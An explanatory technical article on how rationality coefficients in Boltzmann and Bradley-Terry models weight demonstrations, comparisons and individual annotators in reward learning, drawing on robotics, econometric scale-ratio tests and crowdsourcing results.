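# Models of human rationality in reward learning: beyond one temperature per feedback source

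## What does a rationality coefficient do when demonstrations and comparisons are combined?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a *reward function* from human behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing a robot could do, or each answer a language model could write, to rate how good it is. Engineers use reward learning because a reward function written by hand is easy to get wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi et al., 2019) describes a simulated car that was rewarded for driving fast on a highway and learned to spin in circles.

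Two kinds of evidence dominate the field. In a *demonstration*, a person does the task, for example by steering the robot arm to the goal or writing the answer that the model should have given. In a *comparison*, a person looks at two outputs and says which is better. A demonstration picks out one behaviour from everything the person could have done. By contrast, a comparison yields at most one bit of information, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) points out. But people are often clumsy demonstrators, especially when they steer a many-jointed arm from a keyboard, and judging two finished attempts is easier. They also may not want a machine to copy them. Palan and colleagues cite a finding that people want a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they do.

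*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe for language models, in which the model first imitates demonstrations and developers then train a separate reward model on comparisons alone. Joint reward learning instead fits one reward function to both kinds of evidence. This requires a formula for how probable each piece of evidence would be if a given reward function were the true one. The formula has to allow for people's mistakes, and it does so through a number called the rationality coefficient, $\beta$.

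### The choice model

Suppose a person faces a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and option $c$ has reward $r(c)$. The *Boltzmann choice model* gives the probability that the person picks $c$ as

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}}e^{\beta r(c')}}.$$

With only two options, $a$ and $b$, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of comparisons:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

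If one option in a pair is worth 1 more than the other, a person with $\beta=0.3$ picks the better one with probability 0.57. The probability rises to 0.73 at $\beta=1$ and 0.95 at $\beta=3$. A coefficient of zero means the person chooses at random, and a negative one means they tend to pick the worse option. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the noise disappears and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every alternative. Some recent work still uses this limit. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) turns both demonstrations and comparisons into linear inequalities.

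A demonstration fits the same formula if one treats it as a choice from everything the person could have demonstrated. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general framework on this idea. To add a new kind of feedback, a researcher specifies the set of options, which the person may never have seen listed, and a "grounding" that maps each option to robot behaviour. Switching a robot off then counts as choosing for it to stand still from that point on rather than continue with what it was about to do. The framework's weak point is the option set, because nobody observes which alternatives a demonstrator had in mind. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inferred reward.

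### One objective for both sources

If each piece of evidence is independent of the others once the reward is given, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Write $\xi_i$ for the demonstrations, $\Xi$ for all the behaviours the person could have demonstrated, and $a_j \succ b_j$ for the comparisons. The joint objective is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=\sum_i\Big[\beta_D\,r(\xi_i)-\log\sum_{\xi\in\Xi}e^{\beta_D r(\xi)}\Big]+\sum_j\log\sigma\big(\beta_C[r(a_j)-r(b_j)]\big).$$

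The reward function $r$ is the same in both sums. Demonstrations have the coefficient $\beta_D$ and comparisons have $\beta_C$. (Jeon and colleagues write a more general version, with a coefficient for every single piece of feedback.)

DemPref, the method of Palan and colleagues, was an early robotics system of this form. It describes a robot's path by feature totals $\Phi$, such as average distance from an obstacle, and its reward is a weighted sum $w\cdot\Phi$. Demonstrations set the starting belief about the weights, and the robot then refines that belief by asking the person to compare paths. The starting belief is

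$$b(w)\propto\exp\Big(\beta_D\,w\cdot\sum_i\Phi(\xi_i)\Big),$$

over weight vectors of length at most 1. This is a shortcut. It omits the sum over alternative paths in the joint objective, although that sum also depends on $w$. It does make the role of the coefficient easy to see, since doubling $\beta_D$ changes the starting belief exactly as much as showing the robot every demonstration twice.

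Bıyık and colleagues, in the journal version, set $\beta_D$ to 0.02 by default, while their standard comparison model has no explicit coefficient, which amounts to $\beta_C=1$. They tested the starting belief with simulated users on a driving task, a lunar lander and a reaching task for a Fetch robot arm. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons estimated the true weights as closely as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons alone, respectively. Three demonstrations helped more than one on the lander and, in the early rounds, on the driving task. On the Fetch task, three did worse than one but still better than none. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to good demonstrations being harder to produce on that task, so that extra poor ones concentrated the belief further from the truth. A single fixed $\beta_D$ can't correct for this, because it gives a poor demonstration as much weight as a good one.

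### The coefficient as a weight

How much a source counts in the joint fit follows from a short calculation. Let the reward depend on one feature, $r=\theta\phi$, with $\theta$ unknown. A comparison between two outputs whose features differ by $\Delta\phi$ has $p=\sigma(\beta\theta\Delta\phi)$ as the probability that the person picks the first. Let $y$ be 1 if the person does pick it and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood is $\ell=y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$, and differentiating twice with respect to $\theta$ gives

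$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta}=\beta\,\Delta\phi\,(y-p),\qquad \frac{d^2\ell}{d\theta^2}=-\beta^2\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta\phi)^2.$$

The *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate $\theta$, is the second expression with its sign reversed, $\beta^2p(1-p)(\Delta\phi)^2$. Liu and colleagues give the many-feature version with $\beta$ set to 1. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) keeps the $\beta^2$ and uses the formula to choose which question to ask which annotator.

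When the person is nearly indifferent, $p$ is close to one half, so $p(1-p)$ stays close to one quarter as $\beta$ changes. Doubling $\beta$ therefore roughly quadruples the information. A hundred close comparisons from people with $\beta=1$ give about as much information as four hundred from people with $\beta=0.5$.

The rule holds less well as choices become more predictable. With $\theta$ and $\Delta\phi$ both equal to 1, one comparison provides information of 0.02 at $\beta=0.3$, 0.20 at $\beta=1$ and 0.41 at $\beta=3$. Information peaks at 0.44 near $\beta=2.4$ and falls to 0.09 by $\beta=6$. When a very reliable judge compares an obvious pair, the answer is predictable, so it provides little information about the size of $\theta$.

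The second derivative does not contain $y$, so the fit weights a source the same way whatever people chose and whether or not the assumed coefficient is right. Suppose people pick the higher-feature output 73% of the time on pairs with $\Delta\phi=1$, which fixes the product $\beta_C\theta$ at 1. A researcher who assumes $\beta_C=1$ estimates $\theta=1$ from the comparisons. One who assumes $\beta_C=2$ estimates $\theta=0.5$ from the same answers and gives them four times the weight. The factor is exactly four here because $p$ is 0.73 under both assumptions. Suppose also that demonstrations point to $\theta=1$ and carry as much information as the comparisons do under the first assumption. The joint estimate is then 1 for the first researcher and about 0.6 for the second (the average of 0.5 and 1, with weights of four to one). With many features, overweighting a source usually distorts the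 trade-offs between them, because that source determines most of those trade-offs on its own.

For a demonstration, the same derivation gives $\beta_D^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$, where the variance is taken over everything the person might have demonstrated, weighted by the model's probabilities. With two options, this reduces to the comparison formula. When the set of options is large and varied, the variance can be big enough for one demonstration to outweigh many comparisons even at a low coefficient, so demonstrations may still matter when $\beta_D$ is 0.02.

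### Why the scale is a convention

The likelihood depends on reward only through its product with a rationality coefficient, so multiplying every reward by ten and dividing $\beta_D$ (for demonstrations) and $\beta_C$ (for comparisons) by ten leaves every probability unchanged. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right temperature (the inverse of $\beta$) is meaningless until the scale of reward is fixed. The zero point of reward is not determined by the data either. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that comparisons don't identify a unique reward function unless the reward of some reference action is already known.

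With a single source, then, setting $\beta=1$ loses no generality. With two sources, one scale is still free, but the ratio $\beta_D/\beta_C$ is a substantive claim about people. Papers sometimes leave the coefficients out of the algebra, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) does in an appendix where they do not affect the argument. Leaving them out when fitting a reward, however, assumes that the ratio is 1. A prior on the size of the reward, like DemPref's limit on the length of $w$, also removes some of the freedom to choose the scale, because the data must then fit a scale chosen beforehand.

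Economists met this problem earlier, when they began to combine data on what people buy with surveys of what people say they would buy. *Combining RP and SP data* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2007) starts from the established practice of adjusting for the difference in scale between the two data sets. In reward learning, researchers either set the rationality coefficient by hand or estimate it along with the reward. Estimating it is hard because careless choices and weak preferences can produce the same data.

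### Where the exponential comes from

Jeon and colleagues justify the model by maximum entropy. If a person's choices fall short of the best option by an average amount $\epsilon$, many probability distributions over choices could produce that shortfall. The Boltzmann distribution is the one with the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions. Each $\epsilon$ corresponds to exactly one value of the coefficient $\beta$, which decreases as $\epsilon$ increases.

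That correspondence depends on the set of options. If one option is worth 1 and another is worth 0, a person with $\beta=1$ picks the better one 73% of the time. If there are 99 options worth 0 instead of one, the same person picks the better option only about 3% of the time, and would need a $\beta$ of about 5.6 to pick it 73% of the time. So a coefficient measured on pairs cannot be applied without adjustment to demonstrations, where the set of options is enormous, and the fifty-fold gap between DemPref's two settings does not measure how much worse people are at demonstrating.

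Pitis derives the same rule from axioms. The main one, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the odds between two options to depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. Write $\psi(d)$ for the odds at a difference of $d$. With three options, the odds of the first against the second, times those of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third, so $\psi(d_1)\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2)$. If better options must also be more probable, only an exponential, $\psi(d)=e^{\beta d}$, satisfies this. (Further axioms about the value of having a choice extend the result to decisions over time.)

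The argument requires at least three options. With only pairs, many other rising S-shaped curves also satisfy the axiom, so it does not force the Bradley–Terry form on comparisons, which are the data language-model developers use it for most. Pitis also offers the axioms as rules for how an artificial agent ought to choose, and people may break them. For example, given ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all equally good, the model puts 91% of the probability on the paraphrases, although someone choosing between the two ideas might well pick each one half the time. This is a serious objection for demonstrations of text, where almost every answer has countless paraphrases. Neither derivation is evidence about how people behave, so the case for using the model with human data has to rest on how well it fits that data.

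### What one coefficient per source assumes

A joint fit with one $\beta_D$ for demonstrations and one $\beta_C$ for comparisons assumes that, within each type of feedback, reliability is the same for every person, item and situation. People would then make errors at the same rate on a pair of jokes as on a pair of medical answers with the same reward gap. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) objects to the equivalent assumption for demonstrations because a demonstrator may attend closely to one feature of the task and neglect another.

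A rationality coefficient $\beta$ also treats all errors as random. Whenever $\beta$ is positive, the better option is more probable, so the majority is right if the question is asked often enough. A low coefficient can therefore represent carelessness, but not a mistake that most people make.

Researchers have relaxed these assumptions in four ways. The first gives each annotator a separate coefficient, so that careful annotators count for more than careless ones. The second lets the coefficient vary with the difficulty of the choice or the situation in which the person makes it. The third explicitly models demonstrators' skill, so that a novice's mistakes are not treated as preferences. The fourth replaces random error with a model of systematic bias, such as the tendency, cited by Bıyık and colleagues, to consistently avoid or seek risk even when that is the worse choice.

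## How far does one fitted coefficient per source get?

Each of these richer models has to outperform a simpler one that keeps one coefficient per source but estimates it from data. Outperforming a model with $\beta=1$ would prove little, since nobody has a reason to expect that value. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) measured how much estimating the coefficient improves reward learning by itself.

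The main test bed was a 10-by-10 board of tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives each colour a number, and the four numbers form a vector of length 1. Fixing the length sets the scale of reward, so here $\beta=1$ is an assumption about people that could be wrong.

The learner could receive demonstrations, comparisons of two finished paths, and emergency stops. For an emergency stop, the person looks at the robot's planned path and picks the point where it should end. Moves on this board sometimes go wrong at random, so a demonstrator cannot choose a whole path in advance. The model therefore treats a demonstration as a series of Boltzmann choices between moves, where a move's value is its immediate reward plus the reward expected afterward.

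### Calibration on known rewards

Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ from feedback on tasks whose reward function the learner already knew. $\beta$ is then the only unknown in the likelihood, so fitting it is a one-dimensional search. Each calibration used four random reward functions, with five pieces of feedback on each. The learner then used the fitted coefficient to infer an unknown reward from five new pieces of feedback. In simulation the mean error in $\beta$ was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.060 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops.

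This *fitted* learner competed with a *default* learner, which assumed $\beta=1$, and with an *oracle*, which had the true $\beta$ or, where the simulated person was biased, a perfect model of the bias. The main score was normalised regret:

$$\text{regret}=1-\frac{R_{\text{inferred}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{true}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $R$ is the true reward that a robot earns by optimising the inferred reward, moving at random, or optimising the true reward. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than moving at random.

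When simulated people followed the Boltzmann model and chose poorly, the fitted learner did much better than the default and about as well as the oracle. This test favored the learner because its model of the people was correct. The simulations also included three systematic biases, which are harder to handle. Myopic people discount later rewards too steeply. People with an extremal bias attend to the most intense moment of a path and neglect the rest. Optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimate it. All of these biased people had $\beta=1$ relative to their own distorted values, so no coefficient describes them correctly relative to the true reward.

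Fitting $\beta$ still reduced regret for myopic and extremal demonstrators. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default, 0.11 with the fitted coefficient and 0.05 with the oracle (standard errors 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10). Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, but it hardly helped with myopic emergency stops and made no difference for optimism. Across the biases, regret was often much lower with the oracle than with the fitted coefficient.

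Ghosal and colleagues looked into why and found that with myopia, the best-fitting $\beta$ is about the same whatever the reward, so a value from the calibration tasks carries over to a new one. With optimism, the best-fitting $\beta$ changes from reward to reward, and at the most extreme settings no reward function makes the Boltzmann model fit the behaviour well. The model fit severely myopic behaviour closely, but about equally well for every reward they sampled, so the fit could not identify the true reward.

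They also ran a small study with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made demonstrations hard by advancing the board six steps a second and having the marker keep sliding unless the person pressed a key. For each reward function, they fitted $\beta$ on the feedback for the other four, which gave 35 trials. Fitting improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations ($p=0.02$) but made no significant difference for comparisons ($p=0.34$), where people were already close to optimal. The clearest gain came when the learner could choose which type of feedback to request ($p=0.0001$). These tests treat the 35 trials as independent although each person contributed five, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the $p$-values suggest.

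The participants, too, were shown the reward function they were working towards. The experiments therefore show that a correct coefficient is useful, but not how to get one when the reward is unknown, as it is whenever reward learning is needed. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher would have to "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They suggest fitting $\beta$ while averaging over possible rewards instead, but did not test it. Calibration also requires extra feedback. The simulations used twenty pieces to fit $\beta$ before interpreting five, and the learners with a default $\beta$ did not get twenty extra pieces about the unknown reward. Calibration makes most sense if the fitted coefficient can be reused for many later tasks.

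### Why overestimating does more harm

Overestimating $\beta$ damaged the inferred reward much more than underestimating it. For example, suppose a person answers five comparisons and only two reward functions are possible. Under the true one, the better option in each pair is worth 1 more, and the person got four right and one wrong. Under the other, both options are always equally good, so every answer has probability one half. Starting from even odds, the probability of the true reward is 72% if the learner assumes $\beta=1.4$, which matches a person who is right 80% of the time. It is still 64% at $\beta=0.5$, but drops to 17% at $\beta=5$, because mistakes are then so unlikely under the true reward that the one wrong answer makes it more probable that the person has no preference.

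The general result is short. If the person's choice falls short of the best option by $\Delta$ under the true reward $r^*$, keeping only the best option in the denominator of the choice model gives

$$P(\text{choice}\mid r^*,\hat\beta)\le e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}.$$

Each mistake therefore counts as evidence against the true reward, with a weight that grows exponentially with the assumed coefficient $\hat\beta$. If $\hat\beta=0$, the learner keeps its prior, so the feedback teaches it nothing but also doesn't make it confidently wrong.

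Ghosal and colleagues also try to prove that a low $\hat\beta$ is harmless with a perfect chooser, because the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever $\hat\beta$ is. The proof omits the denominator of the choice probability, and the claim fails once it is included. Suppose the first option has only feature 1, the second has only feature 2, and the true weights are 0.8 and 0.6. A perfect chooser picks the first option. Weights of 0.8 and −0.6 make that choice more probable than the true weights do at every positive finite $\hat\beta$, so the true weights are not a maximum-likelihood estimate. The case for erring low therefore rests on the simulations, in which underestimating $\beta$ added little regret.

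Even there, underestimating the coefficient raised the squared error of the reward estimates, although the robot behaved about as well. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constant shifts in reward, which can change the estimates without changing behaviour. Averaging probably contributes too, because the learner outputs the mean of its remaining candidates, and the mean of unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1.

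The advice to err low also assumes a single source. In a joint fit where the scale of reward is free, only the ratio of the coefficients matters, so underestimating $\beta_C$ is the same mistake as overestimating $\beta_D$. Neither direction of error is cautious, so one has to estimate the ratio accurately.

### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated people the same reliability, $\beta$, for every type of feedback and calculated how much the best query of each type would reduce uncertainty about the reward. Demonstrations reduced it more than comparisons when $\beta$ was high, but less when $\beta$ was low, even though a demonstration is a choice from many more options.

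The information formulas from the previous section explain what happens at low $\beta$. Near $\beta=0$, a demonstration provides about $\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)$, where the variance weights all options equally, and a comparison provides about $\beta^2(\Delta\phi)^2/4$. Suppose that 98 of 100 options have $\phi=0$, one has $\phi=1$ and one has $\phi=-1$. The variance is 0.02, so a demonstration provides about $0.02\beta^2$. A comparison between the two extremes provides about $\beta^2$, fifty times as much, because it excludes the 98 options that reveal nothing, one of which an unreliable demonstrator would most likely choose. Since a variance can never exceed a quarter of the squared range, the best comparison is never less informative than a demonstration at low $\beta$ when only one feature is unknown.

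Demonstrations can be more informative than comparisons when there are several unknown features, because a comparison may involve a trade-off to which the person is indifferent, while a reliable demonstrator acts on what matters to them. In a toy model Ghosal and colleagues built to show this, demonstrations became more informative than comparisons once $\beta$ rose above about 1. When there was only one direction to learn about, comparisons were more informative at every $\beta$.

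Only well-chosen comparisons have this advantage, and the calculation ignores how long each kind of feedback takes. Still, the result means that a wrong coefficient can make the learner choose the wrong queries as well as misinterpret the answers. In one simulation, the true coefficients were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the values used to choose queries mattered most. In another, the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1, while the learner assumed 10 for all three. Correcting the values used to interpret the answers mattered more in that case. DemPref's approach of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons therefore suits some people but not others.

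### Estimating only the ratio

One can estimate the ratio $\beta_D/\beta_C$ without knowing the reward. Economists worked out how when they pooled real choices (*revealed preferences*) with survey answers (*stated preferences*). They write an option's value as $\theta\cdot\phi+\varepsilon$, where $\theta$ holds the weights on its features $\phi$ and $\varepsilon$ is everything the researcher does not observe. If $\varepsilon$ has a Gumbel distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, choices follow the Boltzmann model with $\beta=\pi/(\sigma\sqrt6)\approx1.28/\sigma$.

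On this reading, $\beta$ measures the researcher's ignorance as well as the person's carelessness. Hensher, Louviere and Swait (1999) point out in *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* that choices would look random to an outsider even if consumers were perfectly deterministic. Bhat and Castelar, in *A Unified Mixed Logit Framework for Modeling Revealed and Stated Preferences*, see no theoretical reason to expect real choices to be noisier than survey choices, or the reverse.

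Suppose that demonstrations and comparisons each yield a list of fitted coefficients, $a$ and $b$, for the same features. Each list is the product of that source's rationality coefficient and the shared weights:

$$a=\beta_D\,\theta,\qquad b=\beta_C\,\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{a_k}{b_k}=\frac{\beta_D}{\beta_C}\ \text{ for every feature } k.$$

The unknown weights cancel when we divide the demonstration estimates by the comparison estimates. If demonstrations give (2, 4) and comparisons give (1, 2), both ratios are 2. We can then set $\beta_C=1$ by convention and get $\beta_D=2$ and $\theta=(1,2)$ without knowing the reward beforehand.

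In practice, researchers estimate the shared weights and a single relative scale together by maximising the joint likelihood. This is the joint objective from the previous section with one coefficient fixed and the other free. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, credit Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) with the procedure. The two sources must share at least two weights, because with only one, some relative scale always fits and the data cannot be used to test the assumption that the weights are the same.

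Hensher and colleagues (1999) describe a study by Morikawa of travellers choosing between rail and car in the Netherlands. It put the scale of survey answers at 0.27 times that of real choices, so the unexplained part of the survey answers had about 3.7 times the standard deviation, or about 14 times the variance. (The 1999 paper gives four times the variance, which fits the standard deviation.) When people are near indifference, information grows with $\beta^2$, so a survey answer about a close choice deserved roughly 7% of the weight of a real one.

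### The proportionality check

Now suppose comparisons give (1, 3) instead. The ratios are 2 for the first feature and 1.33 for the second. The second feature matters twice as much as the first according to the demonstrations, but three times as much according to the comparisons. Rescaling a list doesn't change these trade-offs, so no choice of $\beta_D/\beta_C$ can reconcile the two sources. A joint fit will still return an answer. If all four estimates are equally precise and independent, the best compromise has a scale ratio of about 1.42 and makes the second feature 2.26 times as important as the first, which neither source supports.

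Plotting one list of coefficients against the other is a quick way to see the problem. If a single ratio suffices, the points lie on a straight line through the origin. The formal version, which Swait and Louviere introduced in 1993, compares two fits. One gives each source its own $K$ coefficients, and the other forces them to be proportional. If proportionality holds, then in large samples

$$2\big[\mathcal{L}_D+\mathcal{L}_C-\mathcal{L}_{\text{pooled}}\big]\sim\chi^2_{K-1},$$

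where each $\mathcal{L}$ is a maximised log-likelihood. The separate fits have $2K$ parameters and the pooled fit has $K+1$, hence the $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

The test's result depends heavily on how much data there is. In the example, the statistic is about 13.4 if every coefficient has a standard error of 0.1, well above the 5% threshold of 3.84. With standard errors of 0.3, the statistic is only 1.5, and the same disagreement passes the test. Hensher and colleagues counted more than a dozen applications of the test by 1999, with few serious rejections, and concluded that differences in noise explain most differences between data sources. That record is encouraging, but some of the passes may come from imprecise estimates.

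Published coefficients can look far from proportional. Hensher and Louviere (1998), in *A Comparison of Elasticities Derived from Multinomial Logit, Nested Logit*, report separate fits to the survey answers and real trips of Australian commuters:

| Feature of the trip | Survey choices | Real choices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | −0.548 | −0.470 | 1.2 |
| Time on public transport | −0.0751 | −0.0096 | 7.8 |
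| Time getting to and from it | −0.0293 | −0.0587 | 0.5 |

The paper prints a fourth shared coefficient, for time by car, with a sign that contradicts its $t$-statistic. The real-choice estimate for time on public transport is not significantly different from zero, so the ratio of 7.8 is very uncertain. Even so, a single scale would have to cover ratios from 0.5 to 7.8. Hensher and Louviere imposed a single scale of 0.475 in one of their pooled models.

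With enough data, the test does reject one coefficient per source. Bradley and Daly analysed three exercises in which about 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine service options. They split each ranking into successive choices (the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on) and treated each position as its own source. Giving each position its own scale raised the log-likelihood by 88, 69 and 117 points for seven extra parameters. It also changed the trade-offs. In one exercise, having to change buses went from mattering about as much as a 20% cut in travel time to mattering 2.3 times as much. But separate weights for every position added another 175, 108 and 180 points for 30 to 42 more parameters, a significant improvement each time. Rankings simulated with constant noise showed no such gains, so the method itself did not produce them.

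A neural network reward function has no short list of coefficients to plot, but one can plot differences in reward instead. To do this, one trains a separate reward function on each of the two sources and uses both to compute the difference in reward between the same pairs of outputs. If a single ratio is enough, the points should again fall along a line through the origin.

### What a failure leaves open

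Rejecting proportionality shows that one ratio is not enough, but not why. Hensher and colleagues list possible causes including differences in values, in the options considered and in the rules for choosing, any of which might come from the framing or order of the questions. In the example of (2, 4) against (1, 3), the demonstrators may have found the second feature hard to control, so their behaviour understates how much they want it. The people making comparisons may have overrated it because it is easy to see. The two kinds of data may have come from different people with different values, or the researcher may have assumed the wrong alternatives for the demonstrations. All of these explanations produce the same four numbers, so the numbers cannot be used to tell which source is at fault.

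Bhat and Castelar note that when travellers are surveyed, what they already do can also influence what they say they would do, through habit or a wish to justify themselves. The same could happen when one person gives a demonstration and then judges outputs that resemble it.

The estimated ratio can also depend on what else is in the model. The usual pooling method treats every answer as independent, although one person gives many of them. When Hensher and colleagues (2007) let tastes vary between people and linked each person's answers, they found no significant difference in scale between real and survey choices. But their estimate for car travel was imprecise, at 2.96 with a $t$-ratio of 0.89. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning that differences in scale and in taste may be impossible to tell apart even in models that include both.

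Passing the test does not show that the model is unbiased either. If the true weights are (1, 4) and people undervalue the second feature by half both when they demonstrate and when they compare, the fitted coefficients can be (2, 4) and (1, 2). These are proportional, so the model passes, but both pairs get the trade-off between the features wrong by a factor of two.

If the check fails, the natural next step is to repeat it within each source, as Bradley and Daly did with positions in a ranking. If comparisons from different annotators give coefficients that differ only in scale, a separate rationality coefficient for each annotator may be enough for that source. If the trade-offs also differ, weighting annotators by reliability will not reconcile them.

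## Should each annotator have a separate coefficient?

Developers usually collect comparisons from many people, some of whom are more careful than others. The simplest way to represent this is to keep one reward function for everybody and give annotator $j$ a personal coefficient:

$$P_j(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r(a)-r(b)]\big).$$

In the joint objective, $\beta_j$ replaces $\beta_C$ in every comparison that annotator $j$ made. The information in a close comparison grows with $\beta_j^2$, so the fit gives careful annotators more weight without a separate weighting rule. A negative $\beta_j$ describes an inverted annotator, such as someone who has misread which button means "better". Because $\beta_j$ is squared, an annotator with a coefficient of −1 is as informative as one with a coefficient of 1, provided the fit gets the sign right.

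### Three annotators and a rank-one table

Suppose three annotators have compared three outputs, A, B and C, so often that we know their choice probabilities. The table shows their log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which equal $\beta_j$ times the reward gap under the model. Log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.5 correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.62.

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
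| Annotator 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Annotator 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Annotator 3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, 0.5, −0.5), so the table has rank one. The multiples are 2, 1 and −1, and the coefficients are in the same ratio. If we set the gap between A and B to 1, the rewards are 1 for A, 0.5 for C and 0 for B.

The fit could have failed, because four free quantities (three coefficients and two reward gaps, minus one for the arbitrary scale) had to produce nine numbers. If the third row were (−1, 0.5, 1.5), for example, annotator 3 would still have a coherent ranking of B, then A, then C, but no coefficient could produce that row from the shared rewards.

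Coefficients of −2, −1 and 1 with all the rewards reversed would produce the same table, so we cannot tell from the data whether one annotator is inverted or two are. Getting the scale wrong is harmless if we only want to rank outputs, but a machine trained on a reversed reward would pursue what people dislike. One convention for fixing the sign is to require every coefficient to be positive, which rules out inverted annotators. Another is to assume that reliable annotators outnumber inverted ones. A researcher can also include a few pairs with known answers. In a joint fit, demonstrations can determine the sign if we assume that $\beta_D$ is positive.

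In practice, annotators rarely all answer the same questions. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove that the rewards and coefficients are still identifiable, up to scale, sign and a constant added to every reward, under two conditions. First, a chain of comparisons must connect every output to every other. Second, a chain of annotators must connect everyone whose coefficient isn't zero, and each annotator in the chain must share with the next at least one judged pair of outputs with unequal rewards. Dividing two annotators' log-odds on such a pair cancels the reward gap and leaves the ratio of their coefficients.

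The second condition is stricter than necessary, because we can compare two annotators who never saw the same pair. If one annotator compares A with B and B with C, adding the two log-odds gives the model's prediction of that annotator's log-odds for A against C. We can compare this prediction with another annotator's direct judgement of A and C.

If there is no link, the coefficients are not identifiable. If annotator 1 has log-odds of 2 on one pair and annotator 2 has log-odds of 1 on a pair of unrelated outputs, annotator 2 may be half as reliable, or the reward gap in the second pair may be half as large. A reward function with a short list of features can supply the link, because each annotator's answers then give feature weights to compare, as with demonstrations and comparisons in the previous section. A neural network provides a looser link. Hosseini and colleagues say that sharing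 a network helps optimisation, but they do not claim that it makes the coefficients identifiable.

### Fitting the rewards and coefficients together

Maximum likelihood is awkward here because $\beta_j$ and $r$ multiply each other, so an optimiser can get stuck. BoRaEM, the algorithm that Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) present in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, breaks the problem into easier steps. Let $\eta$ be $\beta_j$ times the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. The algorithm uses the identity

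$$\sigma(\eta)=\tfrac12 e^{\eta/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\eta^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $\omega$ is an auxiliary random variable with a *Pólya–Gamma* distribution. If we knew $\omega$, the log-likelihood of the comparison would be $\eta/2-\omega\eta^2/2$ plus a constant, which is quadratic and easy to maximise. Since we don't, the algorithm substitutes the expected value under the current estimates, $\kappa=\tanh(\eta/2)/(2\eta)$, or one quarter when $\eta=0$. It then re-estimates the coefficients and rewards, and repeats. With the rewards held fixed, an annotator's new coefficient is

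$$\beta_j=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2},$$

where $d_i$ is the current reward of the option they chose in comparison $i$ minus that of the option they rejected. With the coefficients held fixed, the rewards solve a system of linear equations in which each comparison has weight $\kappa_i\beta_j^2$.

For example, suppose an annotator judged ten pairs, each with a reward gap of 1, and picked the better option in eight. If we start from a coefficient of 0 and keep the rewards fixed, the successive estimates are 1.20, 1.34 and 1.37. They converge to 1.39, the log-odds of being right 80% of the time.

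The products of coefficients and rewards form a rank-one table with a row for each annotator and a column for each item. Each comparison gives information about the difference between two entries in one row. Recovering a table from such measurements is called *matrix sensing*. Theorems show that this problem has no bad local optima if the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank table. Shejole and colleagues use one of these theorems to argue that any local optimum of a re-estimation step is close to the best one.

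The conditions for that result are very hard to meet. With $M$ annotators and $K$ items, the number of comparisons the proof requires is millions of times $MK$ at the tolerance used in the theorem. The proof also assumes that no annotator's comparisons form a cycle, which limits each person to $K-1$ different pairs. Randomly chosen pairs are very unlikely to meet both conditions. The theorem also confines rewards to between −0.1 and 0.1, so an annotator with a coefficient of 1 would never prefer any option more than 55% of the time. The case for BoRaEM therefore depends on its experimental results.

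The largest experiment used 250,249 judgements by 4,091 workers about which of two faces looked older. BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of face pairs correctly by true age, compared with 79.01% for the Bradley–Terry model without annotator coefficients. On 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read, BoRaEM raised accuracy from 68.04% to 69.59%. Crowd-BT, a 2013 method that estimates how often each worker reports the opposite of their real judgement, did slightly better on the passages, at 70.02%.

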